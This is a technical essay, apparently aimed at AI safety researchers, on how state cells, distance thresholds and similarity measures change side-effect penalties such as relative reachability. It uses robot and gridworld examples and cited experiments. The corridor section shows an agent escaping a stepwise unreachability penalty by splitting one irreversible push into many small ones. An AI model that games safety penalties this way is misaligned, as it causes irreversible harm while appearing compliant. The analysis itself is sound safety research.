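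Merging states also interferes with learning the task itself. In *Commit to the Bit*, Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) tested agents in a corridor whose positions all looked the same to them. Ordinary Q-learning, the method used in the gridworld experiments, made no progress even in very short corridors, because it had to give the same value to positions with very different prospects. They solved this by having the agent repeat the same action until it entered a different cell, and it then quickly learned to walk through the corridor.

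The method provably finds the best policy if swapping the states in which the agent enters a cell would never change that policy. The vase example may not meet this condition. The robot enters "standing" with a glued vase if the vase was in shards before, and with a whole one if the robot has just poured the water out. If the robot's task is to fill vases, swapping these two states can change whether gluing is worthwhile.

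### How fast the cells multiply

Distinguishing more states takes more cells. With ten bins for each of d quantities, there are 10^d cells, and the table of R has 10^(2d) entries, one per pair. For a six-joint robot arm in an otherwise empty room, that is a million cells and a trillion pairs, which take four terabytes to store at four bytes per entry. Halving the width of every bin multiplies the number of pairs by 4^d, or about 4,000 for the arm.

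*#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) used simulated robots with 20 and 33 state variables. Dividing each variable into ten bins would give 10^40 pairs of states for the first robot and 10^66 for the second. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) uses the common name "state-space explosion" for the difficulty of learning from such large inputs.

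If |S| counts only the cells an agent has visited, as it did for the gridworld agent, then k and m depend on the agent's experience. A robot that has seen one whole vase and nine different piles of debris gets a penalty of 0.1 for smashing the next vase. The penalty falls as the robot smashes vases in more ways during training.

### What cell size did to exploring agents

Researchers studying exploration had to choose cells for a similar reason. A standard way to make an agent explore is to give it a bonus for entering states it has rarely visited. In a video game almost every screen is new, so visit counts are useless unless similar screens share a count.

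Tang and colleagues grouped screens with SimHash, a method that multiplies the pixels by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. This gives a string of bits, and similar screens tend to get the same string. Longer strings mean finer cells. They tried several lengths on two Atari games, with these average scores:

| Length of the code in bits | Frostbite | Venture |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,869 | 121 |
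| 16 | 3,326 | 0 |
| 64 | 4,029 | 218 |
| 128 | 3,932 | 142 |
| 256 | 4,683 | 263 |
| 512 | 1,117 | 306 |

A 16-bit code has 65,536 possible values, too few to separate situations that call for different play. With 512 bits, the codes reflected trivial details of the Frostbite screen, so the agent treated every state as new and equally worth exploring, and did worse than with no bonus. In Venture, however, the agent scored best with the longest code. The researchers trained only a handful of agents per setting, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the drop in Frostbite is large.

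They also had to reduce the bonus as the codes got longer, because finer cells have lower counts and so earn larger bonuses, which can outweigh the game's own rewards. Relative reachability would need similar retuning of β, which would be harder because finer cells can either raise or lower its penalty.

Cells chosen for one task can work poorly in another. The program Go-Explore shrinks each game screen to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey, and treats screens that then match as one cell. Ecoffet and colleagues had tuned these settings for Montezuma's Revenge, where the program finished the first level in 57 of 100 runs. In Pitfall, the same settings took it to about 22 of the game's 255 rooms before it stopped finding new cells, and it never scored a point. With 16 shades of grey, it reached up to 30 rooms and then ran out of its 50 gigabytes of memory.

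The program did far better with hand-picked cells that recorded only the room number and the character's rough position. It visited all 255 rooms, and its best routes collected about 70,000 points on average. Room numbers helped because Pitfall has many rooms that look the same but are in different parts of the map, which shrunken screens merge.

A later version, described in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), adjusts the cells as it runs. It regularly re-tests image sizes and numbers of shades on recent screens, then picks the settings that bring the number of cells close to a target and spread the screens evenly among them. Without hand-picked features, it scored 6,945 in Pitfall while exploring, slightly above the human average. Other settings had also changed, so the cells may not account for all of the improvement.

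The same adjustment would cause two problems for relative reachability. Each time the cells changed, k and m would change too, so the penalty for smashing the same vase could be 0.9 at one time and 0.1 at another. And if experience were spread evenly over the cells, most of them would represent whatever the agent does most often.

Shields show the effect of cells on safety more directly, because a shield uses the cells to determine which actions an agent may take. The usual test case is a ball that the agent must keep bouncing. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), one method of analysis could prove that a safe strategy existed with cells of size 0.01, but not with cells of size 0.02. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reports a shield for the ball that needed 520,000 cells. Describing the ball's motion in different coordinates cut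 this to 650, but with another choice of coordinates, every cell was classified as unsafe.

### Cells that suit the task but not the penalty

The details that cells record can matter as much as the size of the cells. For Montezuma's Revenge, Tang and colleagues also designed cells by hand, using the character's position, the room and a few other facts. When they added the positions of the enemies in the first two rooms, the average score fell from 5,661 to 1,672. Every enemy movement now produced a new state, so the agent collected bonuses by watching the enemies from a distance instead of looking for other rooms. Even replacing the enemies' positions with random numbers gave a better score, 3,112.

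Tang and colleagues concluded that cells should group states by their relevance to the task rather than by how they look. Many later papers take the same view. Echchahed and Castro describe a good representation as one that keeps what matters for the task and ignores the rest, so a self-driving car can disregard the colour of buildings and the kind of trees along the road. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) proposes splitting and merging cells during learning, based on an estimate of how much the current cells reduce the agent's performance.

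Task reward is the wrong guide for choosing the cells in a side effects penalty. A vase beside the robot's path doesn't affect how fast the robot crosses the room, so putting whole and broken vases into one cell doesn't reduce the task reward. But the relative reachability penalty for breaking the vase is then 0. Adding the penalty to the reward before choosing the cells doesn't solve this, because computing the penalty already requires cells.

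Grouping states by closeness has a different weakness, which is that states close together can behave differently. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025), which still uses SimHash, assumes that all states in a cell lie within a fixed distance of each other, and that rewards and the effects of actions change smoothly from state to state. These assumptions are reasonable for a robot's position on an open floor, but they fail for the glued vase, which can differ from the whole one by a few pixels and be unable to hold water.

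## Robots that test whether they are back where they started: distance thresholds

Cells have fixed borders, so two positions a millimetre apart can fall into different cells, even though positions nine centimetres apart can share one. A distance threshold avoids this by centring the tolerance on the target, so the agent has reached a state once it is within a distance ε of that state. Roboticists in Estonia were using such thresholds on real robots a decade before anyone proposed relative reachability.

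Maarja Kruusmaa, Juri Gavšin and Adam Eppendahl wanted a robot to avoid collisions, falls and locked rooms without a separate rule for each, so they used the single rule "don't do things you can't undo". Gavšin (2011), in *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions*, brings together the main experiments, starting with those in a 2007 paper by all three. The robots test whether they can undo one action, which is closer to UR than to RR. This test requires a rule for when two sets of sensor readings count as the same.

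Exact matching is good enough for such a test on a small grid. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) keeps a running average, Φ, of how often the agent is back in exactly the same state within K steps of each action. It subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where λ sets the size of the penalty. Its test environments, CliffWalking and Taxi, are small grids where exact returns are common. On a robot whose readings never repeat, Φ would fall to 0 and the penalty would be λ for every action, just as UR saturates with noisy motors. Most of the safety gains the paper reports come from a different mechanism, which puts the agent back in its previous state after a bad move, and this is possible in a simulator but not on a robot.

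### The five-part record

Each time a Tallinn robot tries an action and then the reverse action, it stores a record with five parts: the starting state, the action, the state in the middle, the reverse action and the final state. Two distances, each with its own threshold, determine how the robot uses these records:

- **d_rev** compares the final state with the starting state. The return holds if the distance is at most ε_rev.
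- **d_orig** compares the robot's present state with the starting state of an old record. The robot uses the record to predict what will happen now if the distance is at most ε_orig.

Neither distance has to be the same in both directions, so a designer can set the distance from a worse state to a better one to zero, much as the "max" in RR ignores gains.

Gavšin illustrates this with a robot that has one front proximity sensor and can move 10 units forward or 10 units back. Both thresholds are 0.5. If the robot starts 12 units from an obstacle, the sensor reads 2 after it moves forward and 12 again after it moves back. The distance between the final and starting states is 0, so the robot counts as back where it started.

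If the robot starts 8 units from a wall, it hits the wall and its motors stall. It then drives back the full 10 units and ends 10 units from the wall, 2 units farther than it started, so the return fails. The robot learns to avoid running into walls, although nothing in its program refers to walls or collisions.

The result is the same if the obstacle is a light box that slides when the robot hits it. Suppose the robot starts at position 0 and the obstacle is at position 8:

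| | Robot's position | Obstacle's position | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| After hitting a wall and reversing | −2 | 8 | 10 |
| After pushing a light box and reversing | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The sensor measures only the gap, which widens by 2 whether the robot hits the wall and ends up further back or pushes the box further away. The two records are identical, although only pushing the box involves a side effect.

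The robot detects the moved box only because it has to use a fixed reverse action, whereas reachability allows any way of getting back. If the robot could also drive 2 units forward, it could restore the reading of 8 in both cases. This would put everything back if the robot had hit the wall, but if it had pushed the box, the box would still be 2 units out of place, even though UR calculated from these readings would be 0.

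The choice of state variables also determines which actions look irreversible. In the 2007 paper, the robot's state at first consisted of two wheel counters. Every action looked reversible from the counters alone, because the wheels could always turn back by the same amount. Collisions showed up as failed returns only after the researchers added the proximity sensors to the state.

The second threshold lets the robot apply its experience to new situations. At 11.5 units from an obstacle, it can predict that it will be able to return by using the record that started at 12, because the two distances differ by only 0.5. This assumes that nearby states behave alike. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a set of test tasks for robots, includes several tasks in which nearby states behave differently. An object pushed past the edge of a table drops out of the robot's reach, and loose particles spread irreversibly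 once they pass a critical point. A record of a harmless push half a centimetre from the edge would poorly predict the result of the same push at the edge.

### Predicting collisions

Gavšin tested the method on two simulated robots. The Khepera II, which is about 7 centimetres wide, moved around a triangular box whose longest side was 23 centimetres. The much larger Scitos G5 had a rectangular box of 0.97 by 1.5 metres. The state consisted of distance readings from the front, back, left and right. Each robot could step forward or back, or turn left or right. It repeated a cycle of three actions: a random action, its reverse, and another random action that it did not reverse, so that it would reach new positions.

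Before each action, the program predicted whether the robot would collide with a wall. It averaged the return distances from old records of the same action whose starting states were within ε_orig of the current state, giving the closest record by far the most weight. If the average was above ε_rev, it predicted a collision. Both distances were Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between readings.

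Gavšin set the thresholds by hand, at 10,000 for ε_rev and 11,000 for ε_orig. For the Scitos, these are presumably squared distances, because four readings in millimetres can't differ by that much in a box 1.5 metres long. They are equivalent to about 10 centimetres, or two thirds of the robot's 15-centimetre step.

The share of correct predictions rose from 20–40% to 70–90% over 3,900 steps. It started low partly because the program counted as wrong every case where it had no relevant record. A simple form of Q-learning, which divided the readings into cells, did about 10% better on the Khepera and 5% better on the Scitos. Q-learning had an advantage because it received a signal whenever the robot hit something, while the reversibility method had only the distance readings. Gavšin does not report how often the robots collided, so it is hard to know how much better either method was than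 always predicting no collision.

The records also carried over from simulation to reality. A real Scitos that started with 4,000 steps of simulated experience predicted about 65–75% of outcomes correctly at first, and 80% or more after another 900 steps. It could therefore learn what a collision looks like mostly from simulated collisions instead of real ones.

In the 2007 tests on a real Khepera, the robot's wheels occasionally got stuck on the uneven floor. A robot that can't move always ends with the sensor readings it started with, so its actions looked perfectly reversible and the program predicted no collisions, even though the stalled motors registered as collisions. RR would also have missed the problem, because it is 0 whenever the present state and the baseline state are the same, and these sensors can't distinguish a stuck robot from a free one standing still.

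*Physical AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in a laboratory. If the cap of a vial slips in a robot's grip, the cap may already be partly unscrewed, and moving the arm back to its earlier pose does not undo this. If the state recorded only the arm's pose, this would count as a successful return. The paper recommends that the robot find out what has changed before it tries again, for example by taking another look or probing gently.

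### When turning counts for more than driving

In the first experiments, the researchers told the robot which actions were the reverse of each other. Gavšin then tested whether a program could work this out from the robot's sensor readings. A simulated Scitos in a large room moved at random, driving up to a metre or turning up to 90 degrees at a time. Its state was now 421 laser readings across a 210-degree field of view. The distance between two states was the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their readings.

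The program compared the readings before and after each pair of consecutive actions. When two drives or two turns nearly cancelled out, the readings nearly returned to their original values. This gave the expected rule that moving by −X undoes a movement by X.

Turns changed the readings about ten times as much as drives did. When the robot turns, almost every laser beam hits a different stretch of wall, even though nothing in the room has moved. Gavšin therefore used two thresholds, 100 for any pair that included a turn and 10 for a pair of drives. The readings are in metres, so these thresholds allow average differences of about 24 and 2.4 centimetres per beam.

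The looser threshold let through some false returns. A few pairs made up of a small turn and a longer drive passed the test, although neither action undid the other. They passed because a drive on its own changes the readings by less than 100.

The same distance would be a poor way to detect a broken vase. Suppose a vase 10 centimetres wide stands two metres from the robot, with a wall one metre behind it. The vase blocks about six of the 421 beams. If the robot knocks it over, those beams hit the wall instead, and the readings change by about 6 metres in total. This change is below both thresholds, so the robot would count as back in its original state even though the vase is broken. The distance depends on how many readings an event changes and by how much, and these have little to do with how much people care about the event.

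Units can cause the same problem. Gavšin warns that Euclidean distance weights all numbers equally, so the method would be almost useless if some sensors reported millimetres and others metres, or if one reported the time. A clock would make every return fail the distance test once enough time had passed, much like the permanent log.

### Pushing an object and putting it back

To undo a push, the robot has to drive around the object and push it back from the other side, because no single action reverses a push. Gavšin gave the Scitos a model of the room and had it search for a sequence of actions that would put the object back. Each sequence's score was roughly the number of metres driven plus the angle turned in radians, with a large penalty for hitting a wall. The robot treated a push as reversible if the total score for pushing the object and putting it back was at most 20.

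This threshold applies to the effort of getting back, not to the distance between two states. To tell whether the object was back, the robot still used cells 10 centimetres wide. In a first test, the shortest sequences that worked had 11 actions. The robot also correctly classified a push as irreversible when the walls left the robot no room to get around the object.

In the main test the robot had to cover a floor of 5 by 4 metres, as a vacuum cleaner would, with a round object somewhere in the way. Gavšin compared three rules, with five runs for each in simulation and five on the real robot:

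| Rule | Squares covered, of 80 | Where the object ended up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every action | 80 | 1.5–1.9 m away on average | Fastest |
| Never move the object | 76–79 | Almost where it started | At least 50% longer |
| Push only if reversible, then push back | 80 | Very close to where it started | 3–10% longer |

The third rule worked partly because the state recorded only the object's position, unlike the state in the Box test, so Gavšin's robot can finish anywhere as long as the object is back in its cell.

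Gavšin's robot also had to carry out the return sequence straight after the push. Undiscounted UR and RR would not have required this, since neither penalizes a robot for leaving the object two metres away if it *could* put it back.

Gavšin intended the reversibility test as a backup for situations the designer had not foreseen. The designer's explicit rules take priority, so a vacuum cleaner can still remove dirt, which is irreversible but is what its owner wants.

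### Thresholds in UR and RR

A threshold can be added to UR and RR by changing R. The versions below follow from Krakovna and colleagues' definitions but do not appear in their paper. Without discounting, and with no randomness, let

R_ε(x; y) = 1 if the agent can get from x to within ε of y, and 0 otherwise.

When outcomes are random, R_ε is the highest probability of getting within ε of the target state. Setting ε to 5 centimetres fixes both penalties for the noisy robot that drove past a vase, just as ten-centimetre cells did.

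Whether two states count as the same depends on the units used for position. Suppose the state records a whole vase as 0 and a broken one as 1, and the distance adds up the differences in all the numbers. With positions in metres, the threshold ε is 0.05, so a whole vase and a broken one count as different. With positions in millimetres, ε is 50, so they count as the same and the robot can break the vase without penalty.

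Even with sensible units, small changes that each pass the test can add up to a large one. In the proximity sensor example, a robot that starts 9.6 units from a light box pushes it by 0.4. After the robot reverses, the reading is 10, which is within 0.5 of 9.6, so the robot counts as back where it started. It can then move 0.4 units closer and repeat the push.

Suppose the box is in a corridor of length L, too narrow for the robot to get around it. The state now records the box's position x, between 0 and L. The robot can push the box forward but can never bring it back, so from x it can move the box to any position from x to L. It therefore gets credit for reaching every target y that is at least x − ε.

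Now the robot pushes the box forward by h. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the baseline state is the box's position just before the push, which is x. The position after the push is x + h, from which the robot gets credit for targets at or above x + h − ε. The baseline is one of these if h is at most ε, so

UR = 0 if h ≤ ε, and 1 otherwise.

For RR, the lost targets are those that counted as reachable before the push but not after it. They lie between x − ε and x + h − ε, a strip of length h. If every position in the corridor has equal weight, then

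RR = h/L

as long as x is at least ε. Closer to the start of the corridor, part of the strip lies outside the range, so the first ε of movement from the very end is free. After that, RR has no free zone. The tolerance extends the set of reachable targets by the same amount before and after the push, and cancels out when RR subtracts one from the other.

With ε = 0.5 and a corridor 100 units long, the total penalties for moving the box 40 units, before multiplying by β, are:

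| How the robot moves the box | Total UR | Total RR |
|---|---|---|
| One push of 40 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 40 pushes of 1 | 40 | 0.4 |
| 100 pushes of 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The robot thus gets a lower stepwise UR penalty if it splits one large irreversible change into a hundred small ones. Wear inside a cell triggers a penalty when it reaches the cell's border, but here the tolerance moves with the box, so the robot never reaches the edge of the tolerance. Lowering ε only makes the unpenalized pushes smaller, and ε can't be lower than the noise in the sensors and motors.

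Comparing with the starting state instead would detect the drift at the second push, when the box is 0.8 units from where it began. But UR would then stay at 1 for every later step.

The total RR penalty is the same however the robot divides up the movement, but the penalty for each push is small. If moving the box 40 units saved the robot one point of reward, β would have to be above 2.5 to prevent it. In a corridor of 1,000 units, β would have to be above 25 to prevent the same move, so the choice of L matters here in the same way as the number of cells.

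The even penalty per push also depends on averaging reachability over every position. Suppose the designer instead follows Krakovna and colleagues' suggestion and uses a set of representative states, here ten targets spaced 10 units apart. Most pushes of 0.4 then lose no target and add no penalty, while every 25th push loses one and adds 0.1. The total over 40 units is still 0.4, but a robot that needed to move the box only 9 units might incur no penalty. With all positions included, each push changes the average reachability by only 0.004, which a robot that has to estimate R from experience could easily miss.

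## A smooth measure of similarity in place of exact matching

With a threshold, the agent gets full credit for stopping just inside ε and none for stopping just outside. Krakovna and colleagues proposed similarity-based reachability, in which credit falls gradually with distance from the target. They intended it for large state spaces, where an agent may be unable to reach a given state but able to reach similar ones. They described it in the main text of their paper's first version and moved it to an appendix in the revision. They report no experiment with it and leave the choice of distance measure open, so the vase and robot calculations below apply their formulas to small invented cases.

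An agent in state x gets credit for a target y equal to

e^(−δ(x, y))

where δ is a number for how different the two states are. The credit is 1 when δ is 0, 0.90 when δ is 0.1, 0.37 when δ is 1, and 0.007 when δ is 5. Reachability then depends on how much credit the agent can collect over time. The discounted form is

R(x; y) = max over policies of Σ over t = 0, 1, 2, … of (1 − γ) γ^t × E[e^(−δ(x_t, y))]

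where x_t is the state t steps after x. The weights (1 − γ)γ^t add up to 1, so R is a weighted average of the credit along the way and stays between 0 and 1. Suppose the target is three steps away, δ falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0 as the agent approaches, and γ is 0.9. Then R is 0.776. Under exact matching it would be γ³, or 0.729, because the agent would get no credit until it arrived.

The undiscounted form uses only the credit at which the agent ends up:

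R(x; y) = max over policies of the limit, as t grows, of E[e^(−δ(x_t, y))]

Krakovna and colleagues connect these formulas to each other and to the earlier ones. They prove in Proposition 2 that the discounted form approaches the undiscounted form as γ approaches 1. The weights then spread over a longer and longer stretch of the future, until the first thousand steps, for example, hardly matter and only the long-run credit is left. The proof assumes that the credit converges over time.

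Proposition 3 concerns the extreme case of exact matching, where the distance is 0 between identical states and infinite between any others. The credit is then 1 in the target state and 0 everywhere else, so an agent that arrives at step N gets no credit before then and full credit from then on. The weights from step N onwards add up to γ^N, which is the discounted reachability under exact matching. In the undiscounted form, this distance gives the probability of ever arriving.

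### The two vases again

In the room with two vases, let δ be c times the number of vases whose condition differs, and let q = e^(−c) be the credit for getting one vase wrong. Without discounting, the reachabilities are:

| Target state | From the baseline s1 | After vase 1 breaks (s2) | After both break (s4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, both whole | 1 | q | q² |
| s2, vase 1 broken | 1 | 1 | q |
| s3, vase 2 broken | 1 | q | q |
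| s4, both broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the losses gives a relative reachability penalty of (1 − q)/2 for breaking one vase and (1 − q)(3 + q)/4 for breaking both. When q is 0, these are the exact-matching values of 1/2 and 3/4. The ratio between them is (3 + q)/2, so it rises from 1.5 to 2 as q goes from 0 to 1:

| c | q | One vase | Both vases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.497 | 0.747 | 1.50 |
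| 1 | 0.37 | 0.316 | 0.532 | 1.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.048 | 0.093 | 1.95 |

A small c therefore makes the second vase cost almost as much as the first, which matters more when there are many vases. In a room with any number of them, all whole in the baseline, breaking j vases gives

RR = 1 − ((1 + q)/2)^j

With c at 0.1, the tenth vase adds about two thirds as much to the penalty as the first, compared with 1/512 as much under exact matching. However, the penalty for the first vase is only a tenth of what it is under exact matching, so β has to be about ten times as large to protect that vase.

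UR also improves, becoming 1 − q^j. It no longer reaches its maximum when the first vase breaks, so an agent that has broken one vase still has a reason to avoid breaking the next.

With discounting, the penalty for breaking one vase is (1 − q)(1 + γ + (1 − γ)q)/4. Setting q to 0 gives (1 + γ)/4, the penalty under exact matching, which is consistent with Proposition 3. Setting γ to 1 gives (1 − q)/2, which is consistent with Proposition 2.

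The q in the row for s3 comes from an odd kind of partial credit. Once vase 1 is broken, the agent can never reach the state in which only vase 2 is broken. If it leaves vase 2 intact, both vases are in the wrong condition for that target, and its credit is q². If it breaks vase 2 as well, only vase 1 is wrong, and its credit is q. Since R uses the best policy for each target, the agent gets the credit of q for being able to break vase 2, even if it never does. This lowers the penalty for breaking vase 1 from 0.374 to 0.316 when c is 1.

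This happens because δ is the same whether a vase is broken but should be whole or whole but should be broken. The distances in Gavšin's robot experiments did not have to be symmetric, and δ doesn't have to be either. Suppose δ is c for each vase that is broken but should be whole, and zero for each vase that is whole but should be broken. The agent then gets its credit of q for s3 without touching vase 2. Every number in the table stays the same, but no credit depends on being able to smash something. However, the designer now has to decide which condition of a vase is better, and would have to do the same for every other object.

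Similarity also doesn't change the number of terms in the average. Suppose a vase has one whole state and nine arrangements of debris, which the agent can rearrange at will. Even if δ makes the nine arrangements almost identical, they still count as nine of the ten target states, and the penalty for smashing the vase is (1 − q)/10. If the whole vase can instead be nine colours and there is only one kind of debris, the penalty is 9(1 − q)/10. A designer who considers the nine arrangements of debris practically the same state still has to give them less weight in the average, because δ affects only R.

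### The noisy robot

Using similarity fixes the penalty for the noisy robot, which could smash the vase without penalty under exact matching. Let δ be the robot's distance from the target in metres, plus 1 if the vase is in the wrong condition. If the robot is at the target but the vase is in the wrong condition, δ is 1 and q is 0.37.

Suppose first that the robot can hold still between moves. It can aim for a position, try again if it lands too far off, and stay put once it is close enough. By retrying until it lands closer, it can bring its credit for position as near to 1 as it likes, but never exactly to 1, so the "max" in the formula has to mean the lowest value that no policy exceeds. The robot can do this equally well before and after a slow move, so RR for the slow move is 0. After the fast run, the robot gets a credit of only q for every target with a whole vase, so RR is (1 − q)/2,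 or 0.32.

Now suppose the motors tremble even when idle, so that the robot has a fresh error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre at every step. It can no longer keep a lucky landing, and its average credit for position, m, is 0.992 at best. The robot would have had the same trouble if it had stayed where it was. For the slow move, RR therefore subtracts 0.992 from 0.992 for every target, and the miss cancels. After the fast run it also cancels for targets with a broken vase. For those with a whole vase, the credit falls from m to mq, which gives

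RR = m(1 − q)/2

This is 0.31, so the noise lowers the penalty for smashing the vase by less than 1%. The robot spares the vase if β is above 3.2.

UR has no such subtraction, so some of the noise remains. UR equals 1 − m, which is 0.008 after the slow move and 0.64 after the fast run. These values are still far enough apart for UR to work.

The formula also penalizes a robot for pushing a box down a corridor in small steps, which previously had a stepwise UR of 0. If δ is the distance divided by 0.5, each of a hundred pushes of 0.4 units has a UR of 1 − e^(−0.8), or 0.55, and the total is 55. One push of 40 units has a UR of 1, so the robot now gets a much higher total penalty for moving the box in small steps than all at once. Far from the start of the corridor, RR is the same as it was with the threshold.

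However, partial credit applies only at the target. When the baseline is a position the robot has never occupied, routes are missing from a learned table, and partial credit does not supply them.

### States the agent cannot stay in

Proposition 3 depends on the agent being able to stay in the target state, although its statement leaves this out. The proof counts every step after the first arrival as a step spent there.

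Suppose the world alternates between two states whatever the agent does, like a warning light that is on at one step and off at the next. If the target first comes up after N steps, it comes up again at N + 2, N + 4 and so on. With the all-or-nothing distance, the similarity formula gives

(1 − γ)(γ^N + γ^(N+2) + γ^(N+4) + …) = γ^N/(1 + γ)

instead of γ^N. At γ = 0.99, the reachability of the state the world is already in is 0.503, although under exact matching it is 1. The undiscounted form fails altogether, because the credit goes 1, 0, 1, 0 for ever and has no limit. As γ approaches 1, the discounted form approaches 1/2, but there is no undiscounted value for it to match. Proposition 3 therefore isn't true of all states, as Krakovna and colleagues state it, but only where the agent can remain in the target or the world happens to stop there.

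UR is wrong here even before the agent acts, because an agent still in its baseline state gets a UR of γ/(1 + γ), or about 1/2. RR is 0 in that state, because it compares the state with itself, but it is too low for real damage. Suppose a vase sits next to a 12-position dial that advances one position at every step. There are 24 states, and smashing the vase makes the 12 with an intact vase unreachable. Under exact matching without discounting, RR for smashing the vase is 1/2, since the agent can wait for the dial to reach any position. Under the similarity formula, every reachable state has a reachability of about 1/12 when γ is close to 1, because the dial is in the right position a twelfth of the time. RR is then about 1/24, a twelfth of its value under exact matching, even though the dial has nothing to do with the vase.

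*Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper about agents that learn to reach goals, provides a way to correct this. It proves that the discounted share of time an agent spends in a goal state equals the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps to the first arrival, multiplied by the share of time the agent would spend in the goal if it started there. Dividing by this second factor leaves the average of γ^N, which is what exact matching requires. In the alternating world, dividing γ^N/(1 + γ) by 1/(1 + γ) gives γ^N. With the dial, the same division restores the penalty of 1/2.

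The division has to use the same policy for both shares of time, so dividing one maximum by another would not be valid. Myers and colleagues define a distance between states as the logarithm of this ratio, minimized over policies. They note that the division makes no difference in the special case where the agent "can remain at a state indefinitely".

That result holds for exact goals but not for partial credit. Suppose the target is a ball teetering on the edge of a roof, about to fall at the next step and be lost. A ball lying safely in the gutter nearby is similar enough to earn 0.9 credit for as long as it stays there. An agent that starts with the teetering ball gets full credit for one step and almost none afterwards, which comes to about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Dividing 0.9 by 0.01 gives a "reachability" of 90, so UR would be −89.

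Another fix would be to count only the best moment on each path, by averaging the largest value of γ^t × e^(−δ) that the agent attains. This average never exceeds 1, and with the all-or-nothing distance it equals γ^N whether or not the agent can stay in the target state. But it loses an advantage of the original formula, which is a sum of rewards over time. Krakovna and colleagues note that discounted similarity-based reachability is proportional to the value of the best policy for an agent whose reward is e^(−δ), so ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate it.

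The moving belt in the Sushi test also creates states that the agent cannot stay in. Under exact matching, the agent still gets credit for passing through them. Under the similarity formula with the all-or-nothing distance, a state that lasts for a single step has a reachability of at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, its reachability is 0 if the world then settles in a different state.

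The similarity formula measures how much of the future the agent can spend near a state, so losing a fleeting state hardly affects the penalty. Sometimes this is reasonable, since an agent doesn't need to preserve the option of a vase being halfway between the table and the floor. But if a robot blocks the front door and its owner misses a train, the robot has cut off a state that mattered a great deal, even though it would have lasted only two minutes.

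### Units, lamps and shadows

Even where the agent can stay, the results depend on the numbers that go into δ. For the robot with trembling motors, a designer might measure position in metres, centimetres, millimetres or micrometres while still adding 1 for a vase in the wrong condition. The motors and the damage don't change, but the penalties do:

| Unit of position | Credit for position, m | RR for the fast run | Smallest β that protects the vase under RR | UR after a slow move / the fast run |
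|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 0.992 | 0.31 | 3.2 | 0.01 / 0.64 |
| Centimetres | 0.52 | 0.17 | 6 | 0.48 / 0.81 |
| Millimetres | 0.079 | 0.025 | 40 | 0.92 / 0.97 |
| Micrometres | 0.00008 | 0.000025 | 40,000 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Further down the table, both penalties approach their values under exact matching, with RR near 0 and UR near 1 whatever the robot does. UR already fails in centimetres, because the slow route's two moves each get a UR of 0.48, for a total of 0.96, while smashing the vase on the fast run gets 0.81. RR still ranks the two actions correctly in every row, since the slow move always has an RR of 0, but in micrometres a robot that estimates R from experience would need extremely precise estimates to detect the difference.

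A more accurate model of the world does not determine the units. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves this for agents that plan inside a learned model in which each state is a list of numbers. Stretching one of the numbers changes straight-line distances but leaves the model's predictions as exact as before, provided the rest of the model compensates. If two goals lie in different directions from the present state, which one is closer can therefore differ between two equally exact versions of the model. The same would apply to a δ computed as a straight-line distance in such a model. The robot could be closer to a state with a broken vase in one exact version, and closer to a state where it is in the wrong place in another.

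Camera images bring in a great many numbers that have nothing to do with side effects. Suppose δ is the number of pixels that differ between two images, divided by 100. A vase covers 50 pixels, so breaking it changes δ by 0.5. In the same room stands a floor lamp that the robot can push but not pull back, and moving it shifts a shadow that changes 1,000 pixels, or 10 in δ. If half the targets have the lamp in its old place and half in its new one, the undiscounted penalties are:

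- for breaking the vase, (1 − e^(−0.5))/2, or 0.20;
- for moving the lamp, (1 − e^(−10))/2, or 0.50.

A robot that has to either break the vase or move the lamp will break the vase, unless moving the lamp earns it enough extra reward. Dividing the pixel count by 1,000 instead of 100 makes this worse. The penalty becomes 0.024 for breaking the vase and 0.32 for moving the lamp, so the second is 13 times the first instead of 2.5 times.

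A shadow that the robot does not control has a different effect. Suppose wind moves a tree outside the window, so that at each step its shadow falls at random in one of 100 places on the wall, any two of which differ by 1,000 pixels. Whatever the robot does, the shadow matches a given target only one time in a hundred, and otherwise the state gets almost no credit. Every reachability is therefore about a hundredth of what it would be without the tree. This is true both before and after the vase breaks, so RR for breaking it shrinks from 0.20 to 0.002, and β has to rise from about 5 to about 500 for the penalty to outweigh one point of reward. As with the trembling motors, the reduction in reachability cancels for harmless actions, but here it also removes nearly all of the penalty for breaking the vase.

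With UR, the shadow raises the penalty instead. If the baseline is the starting state and the sun has since permanently moved a shadow by 1,000 pixels, UR is 0.99995 with the vase whole and 0.99997 with it broken.

Researchers who train robots to match a picture of a goal have long had trouble using pixels to measure similarity. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) rejects straight-line distance between images because similar arrangements of objects can produce extremely different pictures. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) notes that large objects, such as the robot's own arm, dominate pixel distances. For undiscounted RR, an arm is less of a problem than a shadow moving in the wind, because the robot can usually move its arm back. Both papers instead measure distance in a learned representation, which requires choosing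 what to train the representation on.

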